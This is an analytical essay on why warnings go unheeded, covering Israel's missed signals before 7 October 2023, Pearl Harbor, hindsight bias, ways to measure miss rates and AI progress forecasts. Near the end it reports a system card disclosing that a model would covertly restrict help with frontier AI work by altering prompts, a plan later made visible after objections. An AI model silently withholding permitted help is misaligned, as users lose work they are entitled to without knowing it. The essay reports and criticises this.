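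A seizure is very different from a technical report, but game theory predicts something similar for readers who are merely busy. Suppose that n people have seen an alarming passage. Each would gain b if somebody checked it, and the checking costs c to whoever does it. If they cannot coordinate, each will check only some of the time. A reader who is undecided must expect the same from checking, which yields b − c, as from waiting, which yields b unless all the others wait too. If q is the probability that any one reader waits, then

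b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody checks is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the effort of checking is a tenth of what each reader would gain from it, a lone reader always checks. With more readers, the chance that nobody checks rises, from 1 per cent with two readers to about 6 per cent with five and nearly 10 per cent with a hundred.

Readers can ask on a forum whether anyone has examined a passage. But someone who finds no discussion of it may conclude that others looked and found nothing, when nobody looked. The few officials who saw the MAGIC messages in 1941 made a similar assumption about one another.

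### What Israel knew before 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel. Over the next few days they killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025). Israel had not held a formal state inquiry when Jones and Pinfold wrote. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reconstructs the warnings that preceded the attack, largely from press reports. It was written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

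More than a year before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israel had obtained a 40-page Hamas plan, which the Israeli army code-named Jericho Wall. Hamas planned to strike on a Jewish holiday or a Sabbath, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then attack villages and army bases. The real attack followed this plan almost exactly. In July 2022, the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division told senior commanders that such an invasion was the most serious threat their forces faced. Senior officials believed Hamas could not carry one out and did not act on the warning.

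Sentries who watched the border through cameras, nearly all young women doing military service, saw Hamas rehearse an attack. Its elite force, the Nukhba, practised on replicas of villages, observation posts and an Israeli tank. People in civilian clothes came to the fence with maps and dug holes, at first once or twice a week and later every day. The sentries reported this, and on one occasion their superiors told them the people were farmers. A senior commander threatened one sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

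In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that several Nukhba battalions were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages. She wrote that this was "preparation for the real thing". A senior officer in the unit called the scenario "completely imaginary". The sergeant wrote again shortly before the attack, comparing her email to the horn that the watchman in the Book of Ezekiel blows when he sees an army coming.

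Other warnings came from outside the army. An informant in Gaza told Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. The attack came a few days after that week. Shin Bet's managers considered the source credible, but they expected more intelligence to arrive if the plan were close to being carried out, so they did not pass the report up. The head of Egyptian intelligence reportedly telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in late September to warn of "a terrible operation". Netanyahu denied this.

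Hamas also showed its preparations in public. In annual exercises called Strong Pillar, it and other armed groups staged attacks on mock military posts and practised taking captives. The Associated Press later reported that on 12 September 2023 Hamas had posted a two-minute video of fighters blasting through a replica of the border gate and moving from building to building in a mock Israeli town.

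Hatzav, the Israeli army's open-source unit, might have picked up such material, but it no longer existed. It had monitored Arabic-language social media and state media. The army lowered the rank of Hatzav's commander in 2016 and closed the unit in December 2021. The army also cut secret collection on Gaza, so a preference for secrets does not fully explain the closure. From 2021 Unit 8200 assigned fewer people to Gaza and stopped covering it at night and at weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies, which the attackers later used. Israel was shifting its attention to Iran, to Hezbollah in Lebanon and to violence in the West Bank.

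The video probably added little to what the sentries had seen, but it could have corroborated their reports. Hamas made good use of open sources. Documents found on dead attackers included Google Earth maps showing the layouts of villages and the positions of army bases.

Israeli military intelligence had a devil's advocate unit, created after the Yom Kippur War to argue against prevailing assessments. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head sent written reports to senior officers and officials on 21 and 26 September. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw deep changes in the strategic situation. He repeated the argument in a speech on 26 September and in a presentation the next day to Aharon Haliva, the head of military intelligence. Ten days before the 7 October attack, the prime minister, the defence minister and the heads of the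 army and Shin Bet agreed that Hamas did not want an escalation.

The last warning came about six hours before the attack, when Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would work more reliably inside Israel. Hamas had done the same in earlier exercises. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, discussed the activations with other commanders early that morning. They concluded that this was another exercise and decided to revisit the matter later.

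An exercise was probably the more likely explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that Hamas activated the cards for exercises on four nights a year, and that it launched a major attack once in ten years, always activating the cards first. The activation would then raise the chance of an attack that night from 1 in 3,650 to about 1 in 41. At those odds, a commander should expect a drill but still wake the soldiers at the border if doing so would do little harm. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that one hour's notice would have been enough to close the roads and put the villages' security squads on alert. But the commanders reportedly feared that Hamas would notice any movement on the ground.

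### Why senior officers dismissed the warnings

Most senior officers believed that Hamas wanted to go on governing Gaza, valued the money it received through Qatar and the jobs Gazans held in Israel, and could not mount a large ground attack. Israelis call this belief the *conceptzia*, which is also their word for the mistaken assumptions of 1973. Officers who held it could see the drills as merely for show. Hamas encouraged the belief, for example by giving Israel intelligence on a rival group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in May 2023.

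The people giving the warnings also had little standing. Watching the border cameras is so unpopular that more than 100 female conscripts refused the job even though they faced prison. Hanauer and Connell think officers took the sentries and female analysts less seriously because they were women. Jones and Pinfold find this explanation tempting but warn against relying on it too heavily, because officers also dismissed the Jericho Wall plan, which Hamas itself had written. The head of the devil's advocate unit was a man who could speak directly to generals, and his warnings had no more effect. In 1973 a male lieutenant, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote two correct reports on Egypt's preparations, and these had no effect either. Low rank and sexism may explain why some warnings stopped halfway up the hierarchy, but not why those that reached the top also failed.

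An earlier alarm may have made Israeli officers less inclined to believe the next one. According to some reports, Hamas planned to attack at Passover in April 2023 but called it off after noticing changes in how Israeli forces were deployed. The army dismissed the episode as a false alarm. If the reports are right, the warning was correct and may even have prevented the attack.

The devil's advocate had another credibility problem. Someone whose job is to disagree will write a dissenting report whether or not the usual view is wrong, so the report's existence is almost no evidence either way. Only the arguments in it can justify a change of mind, and a general who regards the report as routine may not weigh them.

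Speaking up was also risky. A sergeant who warned of an invasion that never came would have looked foolish alone, while one who kept quiet before a real invasion would have shared the blame with hundreds of others. Even generals had to be careful. Amit Saar, who ran the research division of military intelligence, drafted an emergency letter warning the prime minister that Israel's enemies saw a good moment to attack. He got permission from two superiors and planned to send it after the holiday, but Hamas attacked on the holiday itself. According to Jones and Pinfold, intelligence officers censored their own reports when these challenged the accepted view of Hamas.

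Many of the warnings never reached anyone who could have combined them. The sergeant sent hers by email, so analysts outside her circle could not find them in a database. On 3 October Unit 8200 briefed Haliva for 90 minutes without mentioning its female analysts' warnings about Gaza. Since the attack, the research division has accused Unit 8200 of failing to pass on what it knew. Unit 8200 has replied that its job is to collect information, and that others decide what it means for the risk of war. Each organisation could assume that the other was judging whether war was coming.

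The wording varied too. Some people reported only what they had seen, others thought something might be changing, and a few predicted an invasion outright. Hanauer and Connell recommend standard terms for likelihood and confidence, like those American agencies use. A commander could then tell a strong warning from a weak one without knowing who wrote it.

### Analysts, leaders or policy

Hanauer and Connell blame leaders most. In their view, junior analysts and sentries identified the right signs, understood what they meant and reported them in time, but their superiors would not listen. Ten days after the attack, Haliva wrote that the service under his command had failed to warn of it, and he took the blame.

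Jones and Pinfold put more weight on policy. They argue that Netanyahu's office preferred to contain Hamas, partly because a divided Palestinian leadership made it easier to avoid negotiating over a Palestinian state. The office oversees the intelligence services and decides what it wants from them, so its assumptions shaped their analysis. Netanyahu denies having had such a strategy. His defenders add that the general warnings of war he received in 2023 never mentioned a specific threat from Gaza.

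The policy of containing Hamas looked safe because intelligence analysts repeatedly concluded that the group was neither able nor willing to attack. But their assessments rested partly on the assumption that containment was working. Politicians and generals could each cite the other's confidence to support their own, although neither had much independent evidence of what Hamas intended.

Most of the responsibility for the failure to act on the specific warnings lies inside the army and Shin Bet. Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that political leaders had been told about Jericho Wall, and the sergeant's reports stopped with mid-level officers. Political leaders bear more of the blame for the belief that made those warnings seem absurd, and for moving troops and intelligence away from Gaza. On the day of the attack, the army had more than 30 battalions in the West Bank and two or three on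 the Gaza border.

The praise for the analysts should be treated with some caution because it is based on warnings that came true. Without knowing how many of their warnings did not, nobody can say how much a commander in 2023 should have trusted them.

### Specific warnings and receptive readers

Erik Dahl found that warnings usually exist before a surprise attack. He argues that they succeed when they are specific and reach a receptive leader, one who takes the threat seriously and trusts the people reporting it. Specific warnings are much more useful than general ones, which are easier to get but too vague to act on.

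Dahl contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then American codebreakers had worked out where the Japanese fleet would attack and roughly when, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to send his aircraft carriers to meet it.

The Israeli warnings can be set against Dahl's two conditions:

| Warning | Most specific content | What the recipients did |
|---|---|---|
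| Jericho Wall plan, 2022 | Targets, methods and the kind of day | Judged it beyond Hamas's ability |
| Unit 8200 sergeant, from July 2023 | Which forces were training, and for what | Called it imaginary |
| Shin Bet's informant, September | A particular week | Waited for more intelligence |
| Devil's advocate, 21 to 27 September | A confrontation "soon" | Kept the existing assessment |
| SIM cards, night of 6 October | Possibly within hours | Assumed a drill |

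No single row gives the place, method and date, but together they come close. A reader who took the first two rows seriously would have known how Hamas meant to attack and that it was training to do so, and might then have seen the SIM cards as the start of the attack. But after the army dismissed Jericho Wall as a fantasy, nobody ordered analysts to look for signs that Hamas was carrying it out. Dahl's two conditions are therefore not independent, because leaders who doubt a vague warning don't ask for the details that would make it specific.

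The case fits Dahl's argument but is a weak test of it, because both conditions were partly missing and we can't tell from the failure whether either one alone would have been enough. Inaction alone also doesn't show that leaders were unreceptive, but here there is earlier evidence that they were. Netanyahu told party leaders in June 2023 that Hamas was deterred, and in September the top intelligence officer in the army's Southern Command answered a briefing on Hamas's willingness to escalate with "It's not going to happen."

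Warnings drawn from public AI documents tend to be vague. A reader can often say that a published method might make some danger more likely, but can seldom say which company will face it or when. By Dahl's reasoning, such a reader depends heavily on finding someone already inclined to listen.

### What AI companies let their staff publish

Some people at AI companies reach correct conclusions that they cannot freely share. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and who commented mostly on how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The former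 employee added that researchers think twice about starting work they may not be allowed to publish. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

This is anonymous testimony about one company, and practice may differ elsewhere or have changed since. Companies also have sound reasons to review papers, such as protecting trade secrets and withholding details that would help criminals. But if reviewers remove bad news more often than good news, outsiders should be less reassured when they hear no bad news.

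Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and that the company's researchers would find it four times in five if it existed. If the company publishes all such findings, silence lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. If reviewers block half of them, silence lowers it only to about 38 per cent. If nobody at the company starts the study because they expect a refusal, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Readers therefore need some idea of what the company would have let its staff publish before they take the absence of bad news in a system card as reassurance.

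### A close-knit field

Much AI safety research outside the companies happens in a small community whose members share friends, employers and donors. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though the article is mostly critical of the community.

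How quickly trusted colleagues share news matters a good deal in this field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

But a community that relies on people it already knows is hard for anyone else to join. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. A customs specialist who noticed something odd in chip imports could post about it on LessWrong, but would have no reputation there at first. Like the Israeli sentries, the specialist might be right and still struggle to be heard.

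Information also tends to stay inside the community. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That is a sensible reason if only other safety researchers need the result, but a poor one if the result ought to change what a regulator does, or what engineers do at a company with no ties to the community.

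Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, keep reinventing methods already published in the specialists' field. If the specialists are right, the newcomers are missing public information that they would have learned by talking to an outsider.

Insularity can also produce false alarms. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with failed attempts to teach apes language half a century ago. The paper warns that a tight-knit group already worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Academics long regarded the community as "very fringe", in Krueger's words. Exaggerated claims give them a reason to keep doing so, and some will then ignore the community's sound warnings too.

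### Reasons for keeping quiet

Some people understand a finding and choose not to spread it. A LessWrong commenter suspected that opponents of an AI race had done this with DeepSeek's V3. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it worried that publishing might speed up progress towards dangerous systems.

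There are serious reasons not to share a correct reading. A technique may attract little interest until someone explains how powerful it is, and nobody can withdraw the explanation. A widely shared claim that a rival country is racing ahead may also lead a government to start racing, even if the claim was exaggerated.

Keeping a reading private also does harm. People who could have prepared for the danger do not hear about it, and others cannot correct the reading if it is wrong. Those who kept quiet cannot show later that they understood the finding at the time, so having been right does not make their next warning more credible.

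How these considerations balance depends on who would find out anyway. Let B be the benefit if the people who guard against a danger learn of a finding in time, and H the harm if people who would misuse it or race because of it learn of it. Suppose the first group would otherwise learn in time with probability g, and the second with probability r. Publicising the finding is worthwhile when

(1 − g) × B > (1 − r) × H

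For a published paper, r is often high, because AI companies have strong reasons to read their rivals' work. If r is 0.9 and g is 0.2, a reader should speak up unless the harm is more than eight times the benefit. For an unpublished result, r might be only 0.1. With the same g, the benefit would have to exceed the harm by about an eighth to justify speaking up. The case for restraint is therefore usually much weaker when the information is already public.

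V3 was a partial exception. Rival developers could read its technical report at once, but politicians and investors were the most likely to demand a race in response, and many of them took little notice at first. For them r was low in December but rose when the stock market reacted in late January. Anyone who kept quiet to avoid encouraging a race delayed the news by about a month at most, and safety researchers and officials who had not read the report lost the same month.

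A reader who fears publicity can instead tell a regulator or a company's safety team in private. The field is close-knit, so this is easy for people who already have contacts in it. But a private warning goes no further if the recipient is not persuaded, which is the risk the Unit 8200 sergeant took with her emails.

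## Hindsight, false alarms and how often readers really miss things

People who read the Unit 8200 sergeant's emails today know what happened on 7 October 2023, but her superiors dismissed the emails before the attack. Critics of AI safety communities also know the outcome when they look back at the GPT-3 paper or DeepSeek's V3 report. If that knowledge makes old evidence look stronger than it was, some supposed misses were reasonable judgments that turned out badly.

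### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In the first of three experiments, people read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account described the strengths and weaknesses of both sides but left out the ending. One group estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Fischhoff gave four other groups an ending as well, a different one for each group, and asked how likely each outcome had been. The average estimates for the war were:

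| Outcome | Group with no ending | Group given this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each ending seemed more likely to the people who had been told it, even though most of the endings were false. Being told an ending also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told an ending to answer as they would have without it. In the third, people who had been told an ending had to guess how others who had not would answer. Both groups overestimated how likely the ending would have seemed to someone who had not been told it.

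In the table, hearing an outcome multiplies the odds people give it by between 2 and 2.7, about as much as a modest piece of real evidence would. If a careful reader should have given some danger a 20 per cent chance when a paper appeared, a critic who knows that the danger was real might put that figure at 33 to 40 per cent. An effect of this size can make a close call look like a clear mistake, but it can't make a remote possibility look obvious. This is only a rough guide to how much to allow for hindsight, because it extrapolates from an experiment about a nineteenth-century war.

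People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had students estimate the chances of various results before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, most remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Gwern recalls that researchers hurried to explain how they had predicted GPT-3's success all along, which fits this pattern, and some of them may have believed what they said.

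The finding has held up well. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

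In a chapter on hindsight, Heuer wrote that it leads intelligence analysts to overrate their past judgments, the officials who read their reports to underrate how much they learned from them, and investigators to think events were easier to foresee than they were.

Hindsight also makes false alarms look sillier than they were. Someone who gives a danger an 18 per cent chance and recommends a small precaution will see nothing happen about four times in five, and the warning will look misguided each time. A community that judges its members by outcomes will therefore punish both missed dangers and false alarms too harshly, and may teach people to stay quiet.

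### Could analysts have avoided these failures?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978) that each of the usual remedies has a drawback. Analysts who always assume the worst issue so many warnings that leaders stop reacting, or react in ways that provoke the other side. A permanent devil's advocate becomes a formality. Competing agencies give leaders a wider range of views, but this also lets leaders pick the one they already hold. Betts thought reform could help a little, but that governments should expect to be surprised sometimes and prepare for it.

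This means a community should not aim for zero misses when it reads public documents. To catch 9.8 important papers in ten instead of 9.0, the reader in the signal detection example would have to accept 1,500 more false alarms. Betts's argument also favours precautions that work without any warning. A company that already limited what its training servers could connect to had less need to hear about ROME in January.

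David Kahn found nothing about a raid on Hawaii in the material Washington could read. In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991), he blamed collection instead of analysis, arguing that the United States had failed to get the information it needed, which it could have sought by placing spies in Japanese naval circles or flying regular reconnaissance over the fleet. Wohlstetter's defenders can reply that the files did support a more general warning, but Kahn's argument is stronger on the question of where the attack would come.

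Readers can be blamed for missing a decisive fact only if it was in the document. Much of the decisive evidence was missing from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic and published their main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up its research, but the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could list what was missing, and added that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders could take METR's conclusions on trust but could not have derived them from the published evidence. Similarly, Kaplan released Anthropic's pretraining loss only on 4 December, so readers who did not use it in November had not missed anything.

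Other scholars think that particular failures were avoidable. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bar (2024) argues in *7 October* that Israel learned the right lessons from the 1973 war and then let them lapse. It drew up a list of signs of war for analysts to tick off regardless of what they thought the enemy intended. It also set up analytic departments in Shin Bet and in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, so that military intelligence no longer had a monopoly. By 2023, in Bar's account, hardly anyone followed the list, and the agencies had drifted back to consensus. Before the attack of 7 October, Hamas disabled cameras on observation towers, and three observation balloons stopped working. On the old list, such problems counted as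 warnings. The division guarding the border knew about the cameras and balloons but put off the repairs until after the holiday.

The balloons are strong evidence for Bar's view, because responding to them would have needed no great insight and little money. His wider explanation is harder to test because it has many parts, including political pressure, overconfidence, too much faith in automated processing and too few Arabic speakers in senior posts, and most of these were also present in the years when Hamas did not attack. Betts could also cite the erosion of safeguards as support, because organisations cut safeguards that are never needed and so look like waste. Forgetting was not the whole problem, since two weeks before the attack the commander of Unit 8200 sent the unit a letter warning that the error of 1973 could happen again.

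If Bar is right, a safety community that has missed something should look for the easy check that would have caught it, then ask whether anyone will still do it after several uneventful years.

### Why famous misses do not give a rate

A miss rate is the number of important documents that readers missed, divided by the total number of important documents. A critic who lists five overlooked papers has supplied only the first number. Readers missed half of the important papers if ten were published in the period the critic covers, but only one in twenty if there were a hundred.

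People also choose such cases because of how they ended. Researchers study Pearl Harbor because the attack came, and forum users argue about V3 because the stock market fell a month later. Nobody writes a post-mortem when a reader understands a paper on the day it appears and a company quietly changes a setting, or when a reader correctly dismisses an unimportant paper.

Even a professional archive can lack the reports that analysts rejected. After 1973, Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Unit 8200, searched for raw reports that had contradicted the conception. He told Bar in 1980 that analysts had judged most of them unreliable and so had never filed them. Historians therefore cannot tell how much contrary evidence the analysts rejected, or how often they were right to reject it.

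It is just as easy to collect forecasts that expected too much of AI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) does this, and includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Reading only about GPT-3 and V3 would make sceptics seem always wrong, and reading only this collection would do the same for people who expect a lot from AI.

### How to measure a miss rate fairly

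A fair test would have to start before anyone knew which documents mattered. It could run like this:

1. Draw a random sample from everything that a chosen set of laboratories publishes, on the day of publication.
2. Have ordinary readers spend their usual amount of time on each document, then write down what follows from it, how probable that is and who should act.
3. Give the same documents at the same time to a panel with several days for each one, and have the panel write down what the evidence supports.
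4. Seal both sets of answers.
5. After a year or two, have judges who have not seen the answers decide which documents mattered, by criteria fixed at the start.

The slow panel controls for hindsight. A document may turn out to matter for reasons that nobody could have found in it, so ordinary readers did not miss an implication if the panel failed to see it too. They did miss it if the panel saw it and they gave it almost no chance, whether or not the danger ever arrives. Judges can later score the probabilities with a rule that rewards honest estimates.

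The main obstacle is the number of documents. To estimate a miss rate of around 30 per cent to within 10 points either way, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the study needs

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81 important documents

If one paper in a thousand is important, a simple random sample would need 81,000 papers. Sampling mostly from papers that a lenient first reader has flagged, about one in 56 of which is important, reduces this to around 4,500. The study would still need a random sample of the unflagged papers, because papers like *Let It Flow* end up among them, and its estimate for that group would be rough. System cards are more practical to study because there are few of them and the researchers could sample passages instead of whole documents.

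A method that takes less work comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If, for example, one team of readers finds 12 documents that later prove important and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists, the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the important documents, there were 20. The two teams found 16 between them, so neither found the other 4, and the first team missed 8 of the 20, or 40 per cent. This assumes that the teams search independently. If they read the same forum, their lists will overlap more, and the estimates of the total and of each team's miss rate will be too low.

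Any such study also changes what it measures, since people read more carefully when they know someone will score them. Dated forum posts avoid that problem but leave out everyone who read a document and wrote nothing. No such study of AI safety readers appears to exist, so nobody knows how often they miss things.

### Documents that people read quickly

Readers can notice a single passage even in a very long document. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with a 319-page system card that also covered Mythos 5. One paragraph disclosed that the company would limit the model's usefulness for work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Other restrictions, such as those on biology, visibly passed the user to a weaker model, but the company would apply this one without telling the user, through methods such as altering the prompt.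 *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought they strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. By the afternoon of 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though it did not remove them. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), flagged requests would now openly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had chosen hidden limits because users can probe visible ones, which therefore take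 longer to make robust.

So a paragraph in a very long document went through all five steps, from noticing to action, in about a day. It had unusual advantages. The model was a major release from a leading company, and the paragraph plainly described something that would be done to its readers. They did not need to combine it with other information, and the company that could change the policy was already watching the reaction.

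The same paragraph justified the policy on the grounds that recent models could accelerate their own development. For anyone concerned with the dangers of AI, that may have been the more important statement. None of the critics Goldman quotes discusses whether it was true, and Willison found the justification "pretty science-fiction". Others took up the question. On 8 July Thomas Kwa, in a piece summarised on METR's *Notes* page (2026), started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher there could do.

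Four months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and within a week Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explained how it had changed his views. He wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and made a large update towards expecting full automation of that research soon. He made only a moderate update towards an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating, because a shortage of computing power might still slow it. It is unclear whether Davidson had missed something earlier. Kwa's estimate had been public since July, but it rested on one company's count of merged code, which is a loose measure of research. METR's researchers had seen much better evidence. The case is useful because Davidson recorded both his old view and his new one, so readers can compare them with later events.

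Readers were just as quick with OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss. Pachocki published them on 22 November because he wanted laboratories to agree on shared safety measures, and he accepted that they would show competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration in two days, using data on 13 models, each tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The data were easy to notice, since OpenAI's chief executive had called them the company's most important publication in some time, but harder to interpret.

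Objections came almost as fast. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) had collected many of them by 30 November. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that the test text was small, and that OpenAI had changed how its models split text into tokens, which can shift the scores. Broader measures of ability also showed no matching break. To explain this, METR suggested on 5 December, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Readers did not miss the implications here, though a slower reading might have been better. Within two weeks they had a large conclusion and several reasons to doubt it.

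Hindsight may also have affected the argument. The explanation from gw, that delayed progress had arrived all at once, may well be right. But gw, like Fischhoff's participants, already knew the outcome, so the explanation is not evidence that readers could have predicted the jump from public information. A dated forecast from the summer would be evidence of that. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

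### Forecasts made in advance

Hindsight cannot change a written, dated forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Several came from LEAP, a panel that asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

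| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above every group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
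| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and their median forecast for mathematics was almost three decades too late. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. He did so in July 2025, and the sceptic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

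Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, was also somewhat too fast overall, as events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annualised figure at $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

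AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September it had settled five forecasts, and four had failed:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- AI would write 90 per cent of code.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site aims to log the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims with short deadlines fail more often than ordinary ones. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a failure. Todd's comparison is fairer because most of its questions went to many people at once, before anyone knew the answers.

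Todd's scoring has its own bias, though, because it was done in October on forecasts for the end of 2026. By then the real figure could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high still had two months to come true. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue looks too high, but it could not yet count as wrong. The gaps on FrontierMath and in mathematics are far too large for this bias to explain. The $10 billion revenue gap is small enough that the choice of question may matter.

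The errors are also related. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster pace continued, so nearly all the technical forecasts were too low. A table with several such failures is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks, because one wrong guess could have produced most of them. Most of the same people correctly forecast no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

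A forecast can also be wrong even though nobody missed anything. Predicting a result midway between two trends was probably a fair reading of the evidence in early 2025. By the end of that year it no longer was, because FrontierMath scores had reached 40 per cent. Anyone who still expected 32 per cent a year later had overlooked a published number.

Todd admits to another error that was avoidable from the start. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, because scores tend to multiply while they are still low. Someone who sees a score go from 2 to 4 per cent in a year and adds two points a year will expect 10 per cent three years later. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32 per cent. The past scores were public, and anyone could have plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts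 were more accurate.

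## Structured analytic techniques and their test results

Few people go back over their own reasoning as Todd did. Intelligence agencies try to make their analysts do so by teaching structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose assumptions and alternatives in an analysis. The techniques were once optional for American analysts, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons, a 2004 law required the agencies to use them. Britain made similar reforms.

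### Five procedures and the errors behind them

| Technique | What people do | Error it should correct |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | List everything that must be true for the current view to hold, then ask how each item could be false | An old belief that nobody re-examines |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) | Set several explanations side by side and rate each piece of evidence against all of them | Collecting support for a favourite explanation |
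| Devil's advocacy | Give one person the job of arguing against the group's view | Agreeing too early |
| Red team | Ask a separate group to think and plan as the opponent would | Assuming that other people reason as we do |
| Premortem | Imagine that the plan or judgment has failed, then write down why | Overconfidence, and reluctance to voice doubts |

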